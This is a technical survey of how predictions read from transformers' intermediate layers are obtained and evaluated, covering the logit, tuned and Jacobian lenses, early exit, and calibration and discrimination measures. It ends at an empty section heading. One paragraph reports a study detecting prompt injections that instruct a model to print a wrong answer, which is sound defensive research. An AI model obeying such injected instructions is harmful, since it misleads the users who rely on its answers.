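# Predictions from the Intermediate Layers of Transformers: Their Reliability and Calibration

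## What an intermediate-layer prediction is and what it would mean for one to be reliable

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) and passes them through a stack of layers, blocks of arithmetic that share one design but have different learned weights. A decoder-only transformer, the usual design for generating text, then assigns a probability to every token that could come next, normally using the vector produced by the last layer. Each earlier layer produces a vector of the same size, so the same calculation can also turn that vector into probabilities. An intermediate-layer prediction is a distribution over tokens, or over the classes of a classification task, that comes from a layer before the last.

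Researchers read intermediate-layer predictions to study how a model reaches its output. Engineers want them because a good early prediction makes the remaining layers unnecessary. They may also help a user judge whether to trust the final answer. "Reliable" means something different for each use, so a reliability figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the predictions were compared with.

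### One token's path through the network

*One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) uses small arithmetic problems, one of which asks for the mileage of a car that covers 75 miles on 5 gallons. Suppose a model has written "75 / 5 =" so far. It computes its prediction of the next token at the position of the latest token, the equals sign.

The model first looks up the embedding of the equals sign, a learned vector $h_0$ (1,536 numbers long in the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Kaplan describes). This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. The term and this description come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In their account, the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, and it does no processing of its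 own.

Each layer adds to it twice. In a simplified version of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell, \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention term $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ brings in information from other positions. Each attention head assigns weights to the current token and the tokens before it, takes a weighted sum of their transformed vectors, and adds the result to the stream. This is how the 75 and the 5 can influence the vector at the equals sign. The feed-forward term $\mathrm{FFN}_\ell$ applies a matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function and a second matrix multiplication to the current position's vector alone.

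After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the residual stream vector. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which many newer models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The unembedding $W_U$, the model's final matrix, then turns the normalised vector into one score per vocabulary token. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them.

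To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "15", "75" and "5", with final scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model's most probable next token is "15", which is correct.

### Reading the stream early

Neither the normalisation nor the unembedding depends on which layer supplied the vector. Anyone with access to the model's internal states can put $h_\ell$ where $h_L$ would go:

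$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what the substitution omits. Write $u_k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds to the stream. The full model computes

$$p_L = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k\Big)\Big),$$

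and the early reading sets the sum to zero. So $p_\ell$ is the output that the network would produce if all its later layers added nothing. Some of those additions come from attention, which means that an early prediction can lack information from the prompt that a later layer would have brought in.

In the toy case, the scores for "15", "75" and "5" might be 1.0, 1.2 and 0 halfway through the layers. The probabilities are then 0.39, 0.47 and 0.14, so the early prediction is "75". The later layers reverse the order of the top two.

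A readout is whatever converts an intermediate state into a prediction. The formula above, called the logit lens, is the simplest readout. It often misreads early states because a layer need not store information in a form that the unembedding can decode, so many researchers fit a correcting map and apply it before the unembedding. Classification networks may instead have a small classifier at each of several depths. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) analyses this arrangement. An early prediction can therefore be poor either because the layer does not yet hold the answer or because the readout fails to extract it.

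### What people do with early predictions

Someone studying a model is interested in the whole series $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_L$, which Belrose and colleagues call the prediction trajectory. They treat each layer as revising a provisional guess. A wrong guess at layer 10 is acceptable for this purpose as long as the readout accurately reflects what the state at layer 10 contains, and it may even be what the researcher hoped to find.

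Saving computation places stricter demands on an intermediate-layer prediction, because someone acts on it. Early exit means emitting a prediction from an intermediate layer and skipping the layers above it. The usual rule for when to exit compares a confidence score $c_\ell$ with an exit threshold $\lambda$. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022), the model emits the top token of the first layer at which $c_\ell \geq \lambda$, and it runs to the end if no layer qualifies. The threshold can vary by layer and by position. The score is often the probability of the top token, though the paper also uses the gap between the two highest probabilities. In the toy case, the early confidence is 0.47 on the first measure and only 0.09 on the second. The system would stop early and write "75" with a top-probability threshold of 0.45, but would continue to the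 last layer and write "15" with a threshold of 0.6.

Checking whether to exit at a layer also takes computation, because the system must run the unembedding to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Kaplan's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the unembedding takes about as much computation as five ordinary layers, so a system that checks at every layer is unlikely to save much.

Early predictions can serve as extra evidence about whether to trust the final answer, in which case the full network still runs. A final answer of "15" might deserve more trust if "15" already led at half depth than if it overtook "75" in the last layer, but this has to be measured. Belrose and colleagues examine a related idea, that an unusual sequence of predictions across the layers could reveal an input crafted to manipulate the model. For this use, the early predictions can be wrong, as long as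 their pattern differs between good and bad final outputs.

### Agreement, correctness and success

The literature on early predictions uses three standards. Agreement is how often the early prediction matches what the full model would have output, whether or not that output is true. Kaplan calls this fidelity and warns that it differs from comparison with ground truth. Correctness is whether a single prediction is right, for example, whether it matches the token that came next in an existing text or the correct letter in a multiple-choice question. Task success is whether the finished output accomplishes the task. In the mileage problem, that means the user learns that the car gets 15 miles per gallon.

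All three can differ on the mileage problem. If the full model would open its answer with "Divide" and an early layer predicts "Split", the two disagree but the task does not suffer. If the full model would write "15" at the decisive position and the early layer predicts "75", that single disagreement makes the answer wrong. Kaplan estimates that a typical response has about two hundred tokens, of which perhaps five determine the result, so an output that matched the full model everywhere except at one digit of the answer would score 99.5 percent on agreement and still be wrong. If the full model would wrongly write "16", an early layer that also predicts "16" agrees with it but is wrong, while one that predicts the correct answer, "15", counts as a failure of agreement.

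For single predictions with one right answer, the early layer's accuracy can differ from the full model's by no more than the rate at which they disagree, because they disagree whenever only one of them is right. If the full model is right 60 percent of the time and the early layer agrees with it 90 percent of the time, the early layer's accuracy lies between 50 and 70 percent. This limit holds only when both predictions start from the same preceding text, and it does not limit how much accuracy can change on a whole task whose result depends on a few tokens.

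Correctness is also hard to define for open-ended text. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a target sentence that calls a concert "wonderful and long". An output that says "long and wonderful" differs from the target at the first adjective, yet most readers would accept it as equivalent. They therefore set requirements on whole outputs, in two versions. *Textual consistency* limits the average dissimilarity between the early-exit output and the full model's output. *Risk consistency* compares both outputs with reference answers and limits how much worse the early-exit output may be. Textual consistency applies agreement to the whole text and is easy to test because it needs no reference answers. But as with agreement, the full model's mistakes become part of the target.

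### Calibration

A prediction comes with a probability, and an exit rule relies on that number. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the observed rate of being correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence,

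$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite sample can test this at every value of $p$, so investigators sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare averages within each bin. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence, as Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) note in *Calibration Across Layers*. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds.

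Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ the total number. Take 100 early predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.9, and 45 of these are correct, an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. Forty have confidence 0.5, and 22 are correct, an accuracy of 0.55 and a gap of 0.05. Then

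$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11.$$

The ECE doesn't show that the larger group is overconfident and the smaller one slightly underconfident. It also depends on how the predictions are binned. If all 100 were in a single bin, the average confidence would be 0.74 and the accuracy 0.67, so the ECE would be only 0.07 because the two errors partly cancel. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) lists this sensitivity to binning among the standard complaints about ECE, along with its use of only the highest probability in each distribution. The second complaint matters for language models because they often sample from several likely tokens, and two early layers with the same ECE can spread the rest of their probability quite differently.

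Any calibration figure also depends on whether "correct" in the definition means true or the same as the full model's output. Schuster and colleagues train one of their confidence measures to predict the latter. If an early layer's predictions have 90 percent confidence and match the full model's 90 percent of the time, that confidence is calibrated as a forecast of the full model's output. If the full model is right only 60 percent of the time, the same confidence is much too high as a forecast of the truth. Papers on early exit also use "calibrating" to mean choosing a threshold $\lambda$ on sample data, which can leave the confidence values unchanged.

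### Why calibration is not enough

Pavlovic describes a data set of ten animals, seven of them cats, and a predictor that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust because it is the same for all ten. The confidence is also useless as an exit rule, since a threshold below 0.7 accepts every answer, including the three errors, and a threshold above 0.7 accepts none.

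A limitation of calibration is that it describes groups of predictions. Kubaty and colleagues explicitly define it relative to a way of grouping inputs, and the usual definition groups all inputs that receive the same confidence. For example, a model might make 100 early predictions with confidence 0.7, half of them for connecting words and half for digits. If 48 of the word predictions and 22 of the digit predictions are right, the group is perfectly calibrated, but a system that relies on the digit predictions will be wrong in 28 of 50 cases.

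What the cat predictor lacks is discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the contrast as one between knowing the average error rate and knowing which particular answers are the errors. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting one half, as in the formula in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026):

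$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{P}(C^+ = C^-).$$

Here $C^+$ is the confidence of the correct prediction and $C^-$ is the confidence of the wrong one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and the cat predictor gets 0.5 because every comparison is a tie.

The 100 early predictions from the ECE example include 67 correct and 33 wrong ones, which make 2,211 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in 45 × 18 = 810 pairs. Another 1,071 pairs are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore (810 + 535.5) / 2,211, or about 0.61, not far above chance. Relabelling every 0.9 as 0.75 and every 0.5 as 0.55 reduces the ECE to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.61 because the order of the predictions has not changed.

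Confidence can also rank predictions well while being poorly calibrated. If every correct prediction had confidence 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95, a threshold of 0.97 would separate them perfectly, even though none of the predictions with confidence 0.95 would be right. But finding that threshold would require a sample of predictions already checked for correctness. If confidence is calibrated, the operator can skip this step, at least on inputs like those used to measure the calibration. If the operator accepts only predictions with confidence 0.9 or above, on average at least 90 percent of them will be right. There may be few such predictions, though, and in the relabelled example there are none.

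## How the output matrix reads early states, and why it misreads them

The logit lens reads out an earlier state by applying the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to it. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the method and tried it on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Its main examples come from a version with 48 layers, a 1,600-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

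The post shows the top token at every second layer for a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Many of the early guesses were wrong but sensible, though the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. After "model with 175", some intermediate layers gave "million" and the full model predicted a comma, while the abstract continues with "billion". After "an aut", the top token was at first "oreceptor" and later "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". By the middle layers, the full model's final choice often ranked near the top even where it was not first.

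This evidence consists of plots for a few passages, with no averages over a large body of text, and nostalgebraist warned that the states probably hold information that scores over tokens do not show. In one example, the prompt contains the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word reaches the top of the ranking only in the last few layers. The logit lens cannot show whether attention brings the word to that position only then or the state held it earlier in a form that the unembedding could not decode.

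### How a state can hold the answer and give the wrong one

The logit lens need not work, but nostalgebraist offers two reasons why it might. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the coordinates stay the same from layer to layer unless training changes them. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favors many small changes over a few large ones. Belrose and colleagues found some support for this in a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models for research, where removing any single layer except the first barely raised the loss. But the logit lens leaves out all the later layers at once, and their small contributions can add up to a large one.

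Training adjusts the unembedding matrix to give good probabilities for final states, but it doesn't constrain the scores the matrix would give to a state from layer 12. nostalgebraist points out that a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 while each layer first rotated the vector. The rotation would preserve all the information, but the logit lens would produce nonsense.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, the state has two numbers, and there is no normalisation. The unembedding's row for A is (4, 0) and its row for B is (0, 4). A final state of (1, 0.2) then gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 0.8, so A has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-3.2})$, about 96 percent. Now suppose an earlier layer holds the same vector rotated by 90 degrees, (−0.2, 1), and the later layers rotate it back. The unembedding gives this earlier state scores of −0.8 for A and 4 for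 B, so B has a probability of about 99 percent. The earlier state contains the same information as the final one, since the opposite rotation recovers the final state exactly. But the early reading is wrong and more confident than the correct one, so a system that stops early whenever confidence exceeds 0.95 would output B.

A constant shift can cause the same error without any rotation. Suppose the later layers add (1, −0.7) to the state for every input. An early state of (0, 0.9) then ends up as (1, 0.2), and the full model predicts A. The logit lens gives the early state a score of 0 for A and 3.6 for B, so B gets a probability of about 97 percent. The shift carries no information about the input, but leaving it out reverses the prediction.

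Belrose and colleagues suggest that the constant shift may cause the logit lens's failures, and they also measured changes of coordinates directly. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they computed a covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the state varies and which entries vary together. The matrices differed more as the layers got further apart, and the last layer's matrix often differed sharply from those just before it. Two outlier dimensions, entries with far larger variance than all the others, also appear at layer 4. They can distort an early reading because normalisation shrinks the other entries when one is very large.

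### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, passes the state through an affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a constant vector) before the normalisation and the unembedding:

$$p_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Each layer has its own $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, while the unembedding is unchanged. In the rotation example, $A_\ell$ would be the opposite rotation and $b_\ell$ would be zero. In the constant-shift example, $A_\ell$ would be the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ would be (1, −0.7).

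The fit minimises the average KL divergence between the full model's distribution and the early one:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L\,\|\,p_\ell^{\text{tuned}})\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as $q$ assigns less probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. The tuned lens is trained to match the full model's output rather than the actual next token. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the map for learning anything beyond what the model has learned. Each map starts as the identity and is trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 65 million tokens.

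"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" compares the logit lens and the tuned lens by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a readout gives to the token that came next. A perplexity of 10 means the readout is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On 16.4 million tokens of held-out text, the tuned lens had lower perplexity at every depth in the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B, a model of similar design with 20 billion parameters.

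The logit lens did worst on model families other than GPT-2. On a passage that Belrose and colleagues fed to GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in a variant that kept the model's last layer. On BLOOM, a multilingual model, and on the smallest model in Meta's OPT family, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the token that the model had just read. Taken at face value, this would mean that the model was predicting that the token would repeat. The lens almost never returns the input token at GPT-2's early layers, so the kind of information it extracts differs between models.

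Belrose and colleagues also measured bias, meaning a systematic preference for some tokens over others. They averaged each lens's distribution over the whole dataset and computed its KL divergence from the average final distribution. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a divergence of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia's 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure. The tuned lens had much lower bias. A large bias makes it hard to interpret the early predictions as a guess that improves with evidence, because anyone who knew the bias could predict which way the guess would move.

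The maps that Belrose and colleagues fitted to each layer also work on nearby layers. In Pythia 12B, the loss from using a map on the wrong layer tended to be smaller when the two layers' covariance matrices were more similar (rank correlation −0.78). We would expect this if much of what the maps do is undo a gradual change of coordinates across layers.

Belrose and colleagues tested how well the lenses help detect prompt injections, which are inputs that tell a model to ignore its instructions. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to print a particular wrong answer, and gave the layer-by-layer predictions to a standard outlier detector fitted only on normal prompts. With the tuned lens, the detector reached an AUROC of 1.00 on five of the tasks. With the logit lens, it scored between 0.61 and 0.79 on four of those five. However, a method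 that uses no lens and measures how far a middle-layer state lies from normal ones also reached 1.00 on the same five tasks, and on another task it scored 1.00, against 0.68 with the tuned lens. The states therefore contained evidence of the attack, and the logit lens lost much of it, but detecting the attack did not require turning states into tokens.

### What the correction has to do

To see how elaborate the map must be, Kaplan compared several versions at layer 12 of a 24-layer Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. Kaplan measured acceptance, counting an early token as acceptable if it is among the full model's most probable tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability. This is more lenient than requiring the full model's top token.

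The raw unembedding achieved an acceptance of 0.003–0.014, depending on the kind of text. Applying a rotation first raised acceptance only to 0.05–0.10. A rotation with a single scale factor reached 0.35–0.47, and an unrestricted matrix reached 0.61–0.78. Part of the matrix's advantage may come from the fitting method, because Kaplan fitted the rotation to bring the early states as close as possible to the final ones, but fitted the matrix directly to predict the tokens that the model chose.

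Kaplan explains the gap between the scaled rotation and the full matrix by the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches or shrinks a vector along different directions. The median was 1.01, but the largest was 118 times the smallest, and the matrix shrank a minority of directions by up to fifty times. A rotation with one scale factor cannot shrink some directions and leave others alone. (The median is less informative than it looks, because the fit began at the identity, whose singular values are all 1.)

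Results on another model suggest why selective shrinking helps. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) examined Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. At layer 15, the 128 directions along which the states vary most overlapped by only 4 percent with the 128 directions that best predict the last layer's output. If the largest components of an early state are mostly irrelevant to the prediction, a readout has to shrink them so that the relevant ones can affect its output.

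The effect of the scale factor, fitted at 10.4, is harder to explain. Kaplan attributes it to the smaller size of early states. But the final normalisation in Qwen models is RMSNorm, which gives practically the same output for a vector and for 10.4 times that vector. Even without normalisation, multiplying every score by the same positive number would not change the top token, and acceptance depends only on the top token. Kaplan's appendix on fitting does not address this.

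Adding a constant vector, as the full readout does, would make scale matter. In the two-token example, a rotated state of (0.1, 0.02) plus a constant of (0, 0.5) gives (0.1, 0.52), which favours B. Multiplying the state by 10.4 before adding the constant gives about (1.04, 0.71), which favours A, and no later normalisation can undo the change. Kaplan does not mention a constant for the rotated versions, so the jump from 0.10 to 0.35 is weak evidence about the role of size. This doubt does not affect the much larger difference between the raw unembedding and the full matrix.

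Kaplan also tried a more flexible readout, which adds a small neural network to the affine map and triples the number of parameters. Acceptance on held-out text rose only from 0.638 to 0.645, while accuracy on the training positions rose to 0.954. Kaplan concludes that the readout is limited by the information available at that depth. The data are thin for that conclusion, because the fitting set for this model had only about 21,000 token positions, few enough for the larger readout to memorise. Fitting on more text might produce a better map.

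### Text that the readout was not fitted on

A fitted readout can also fail on text that differs from the text it was fitted to. Kaplan fitted separate readouts to the model's answers on three kinds of request: explaining everyday phenomena in prose, completing Python functions, and extracting key facts from short news passages. A fourth readout was fitted to all three sets. All four were applied at layer 12, and the table gives their acceptance on held-out answers.

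| Readout fitted on | Prose | Code | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.663 | 0.165 | 0.279 |
| Code | 0.419 | 0.622 | 0.261 |
| Extraction | 0.177 | 0.072 | 0.773 |
| All three | 0.635 | 0.606 | 0.779 |

The prose readout loses three quarters of its acceptance on code. Another matrix of the same size at the same layer reaches 0.622 on the same code states, so the states themselves don't cause the drop. The combined readout comes within three percentage points of each specialist, so one matrix can work for all three kinds of text if the fitting data include them. The extraction readout may transfer worst partly because it had only about 2,000 training positions, a fifth as many as each of the other two.

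Belrose and colleagues had more success with transfer when they fitted a tuned lens on Meta's LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers had fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, this lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens fitted on Vicuna itself. On a set of assistant conversations, they found no significant difference, even though both the model and the text had changed. The breadth of the fitting data probably explains much of why the lens transferred better than Kaplan's, since Belrose and colleagues used a broad sample of text and thousands of times as many tokens.

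*Sparse Readout Prism* reports that a lens fitted on English text and one fitted on Chinese text indicate different languages for the same hidden state. A researcher asking which language a model "thinks in" could therefore get either answer, depending on the fitting data. As a control, the paper proposes a method that uses no text. It approximates the rows of the unembedding as combinations of shared features, which splits any token's score into a baseline, a contribution from each feature and a remainder. The accompanying software does not show this breakdown when the approximation is too poor. On 77 of 80 prompts, the same feature made the largest contribution under both lenses, so the two readings had more in common than their top tokens suggested.

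### Trained output heads on Mistral 7B

One can train a new output layer for each exit instead of correcting the state. Salfati attached a normalisation layer and a full output matrix at three depths of Mistral 7B, initialised each pair from the model's final head, and trained it for 500 steps on 8,192 tokens of Wikipedia text. Training raised agreement with the full model's top token from 5.5 to 30.2 percent at block 15, from 19.6 to 40.4 percent at block 23, and from 33.7 to 49.4 percent at block 27.

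These figures confirm on a larger model that the raw unembedding misses much of what an early state contains. They don't reliably measure how much the state contains in total, because an output matrix for Mistral has more than 100 million weights, far too many to determine from 8,192 tokens. Belrose and colleagues had already found that a new unembedding needs many more training steps and larger batches than an affine map, and often ends up with worse perplexity. Fine-tuning runs with 866,000 tokens, on Mistral and two smaller models, brought agreement to between 35 and 53 percent. Salfati had at first interpreted the 30 percent as the share of tokens that are computationally easy, but accepts in the paper that this earlier ceiling reflected a lack of training data.

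Salfati also tested stopping the model at the first of the three heads whose top probability exceeded a threshold. The full model's perplexity on held-out text was 11.32. A threshold of 0.95 saved 6.4 percent of the computation and raised perplexity to 15.63, and a threshold of 0.5 saved 26.9 percent and raised it to 47.07. Salfati attributes these increases to the heads often being confident when they are wrong. Training had made the heads agree with the model far more often, but their confidence was still not a reliable guide to when to stop. The evaluation used only 16 samples of text, so the exact values are uncertain, but a rise in perplexity of more than a third at the strictest threshold is large for a 6.4 percent saving.

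### Whether a fitted readout shows what the model uses

A more basic objection to fitting is that the map might predict the model's output from parts of the state that the later layers never use. An affine map for a state of 896 numbers has about 800,000 adjustable parameters, which gives it room to do this. Suppose a state encodes that the text is a list of French cities, but the model produces "Paris" by copying it from an earlier sentence. A map could learn to predict "Paris" from the kind of list alone, so it would match the model's output but misrepresent how the model works.

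To test this objection, Belrose and colleagues first searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affect the tuned lens. For each direction, they replaced the state's component along it with its average over a dataset and measured how much the lens's output changed. They then made the same replacement inside the model and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a direction's effect on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its effect on the model. If the objection were right, some directions would strongly affect the lens but barely affect the model, but they found none at that layer.

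Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the outputs of the lens and the model change in the same way. For one token at a time, they replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from a different input, then compared the resulting change in the lens's distribution with the change in the model's. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the two changes were more alike at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens depends mainly on information that the model ignores, but they do not establish whether it combines the information as the model does.

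Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give reasons to think that it does not. They compared several lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and almost all of its difference from the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$. When they removed the constant, the two lenses gave nearly the same distributions. A constant can raise the scores of common tokens for every input, which lowers perplexity and corrects bias without extracting more information from the state. It may still be the right correction, as in the constant-shift example, but a gain in perplexity that comes from the constant is not evidence that an early layer has begun to compute the answer.

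Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer. One prompt requires the model to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 percent of the way through the network, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. The logit lens showed both words in the upper layers, but only uninterpretable fragments before 58 percent depth. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the tuned lens detects early signs of what kind of token the answer will be, then gives the most likely token of that kind.

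Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, does not fit a map to the model's predictions. It measures how small changes to an early state affect the final state. The matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

averages this effect over a thousand text samples, over positions $t$, and over the same and all later positions $t'$. The lens then computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$. In the rotation example, $J_\ell$ is the opposite rotation, so the Jacobian lens correctly gives A. In the constant-shift example, it repeats the logit lens's mistake, because adding a constant has no effect on how changes propagate.

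Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts on which the model has to compute a known intermediate concept, such as "Mars", that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets, and the tuned lens came last. This comparison disadvantages the tuned lens because it is trained to predict the model's output. Interventions on the model provide stronger evidence for the Jacobian lens. On multi-step questions, removing its direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. In models of three sizes, swapping one concept for another along the Jacobian lens's directions also produced the corresponding answer more often than swapping along the other lenses' directions.

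The order reverses when the lenses are ranked by agreement with the model's own next-token prediction. The tuned lens was best at every depth. The Jacobian lens was worst, and through most of the network it was further from the final distribution than even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues accept this because they want to inspect the computation, not predict its result. Someone who wants to stop the computation early mainly needs the result, so they can use a lens that skips intermediate steps as long as it predicts the right token. But a shortcut learned from one body of text may not work on another, which could partly explain what happened to Kaplan's specialised readouts.

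In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a self-described beginner's experiment on two small versions of GPT-2, the Jacobian lens also did worse than the logit lens at next-token prediction. It ranked the model's own top token lower at all 11 layers of the smaller version and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. Gurnee and colleagues report the same weakness, so this result contradicts them less than the title suggests. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions further on, which is closer to its intended purpose. However, the experiment fitted the Jacobian lens on at most 150 text samples, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

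The post's checks on its measurements apply to any readout. One altered version of the Jacobian lens seemed to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts, and these were fillers such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often right, so a readout can score well on rank while hardly responding to the input. Both lenses include a constant from GPT-2's final step that favours frequent tokens. Subtracting it worsened the logit lens's typical rank for the model's top token at the first layer from 43 to 910, which shows that most of the apparent early success came from word frequency.

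## How early the final prediction appears in models not trained to stop early

To find out how early a model's final prediction appears, researchers leave the model's weights unchanged, run every layer, and compare each layer's top token with the last layer's. They can date the prediction in two ways. The first match is the earliest layer whose top token equals the final one. The settling layer is the earliest layer from which the top token no longer changes. With $t_\ell$ for the top token at layer $\ell$ of $L$,

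$$\ell_{\text{match}} = \min\{\ell : t_\ell = t_L\}, \qquad \ell_{\text{settle}} = \min\{\ell : t_k = t_L \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\}.$$

If the top tokens after each layer of a five-layer model are "the", "15", "75", "15" and "15", the first match is at layer 2 and the prediction settles at layer 4. For a given readout, exiting at the first match skips as many layers as possible without changing the output. No system can follow this rule in practice, because the final token is known only after the full network has run.

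### Frequent words at the early layers

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) gave Wikipedia passages cut off at random points to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They used the tuned lens to read each layer's top prediction for the next token, then grouped the predictions by how common the predicted token is in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text, but they made up more than 75 percent of the top predictions at layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B and about a third at its final layer. Tokens outside the thousand most common were the top prediction for only about 10 percent of passages at early layers, and for about four times as many at the last layer.

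Later layers change most of these early predictions. In Pythia-6.9B, they changed almost 80 percent of the layer-1 predictions that were among the ten most common tokens, and the pattern in Llama3-8B was similar. When layer 1 predicted a rare token, later layers changed it almost every time. The share of predictions changed falls with depth, and Gupta and colleagues summarise it as 60 to 80 percent for early layers. In their "guess-then-refine" account, a common word is the best guess when little context is available, and later layers replace it with a word that fits the context.

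The overturn rate is one minus agreement, so it depends on the readout. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominate the predictions at early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known problems with early states. They ran two checks on the tuned lens. In the first, each token's average probability at an early layer was close to its average at the last layer, and they conclude that the lens doesn't favour common tokens. But a lens that ignored the state and always returned the model's average output would pass this check perfectly, even though its top token would always be the most common one.

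In the second, more informative check, they refitted the lens for Pythia-6.9B after cutting the weight of the token "the" in the fitting loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction at early layers. This is evidence against the idea that the lens predicts common words just because they appear often in the fitting data, though the check covered only one token. However, Gurnee and colleagues found that the early tuned lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5 does little more than add a constant. Early states may hold little information about the next token, in which case the common words come from the lens itself. Either way, most of these predictions differ from the final one, so exiting early on them would usually change the output.

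### Easy words, facts and multiple-choice answers

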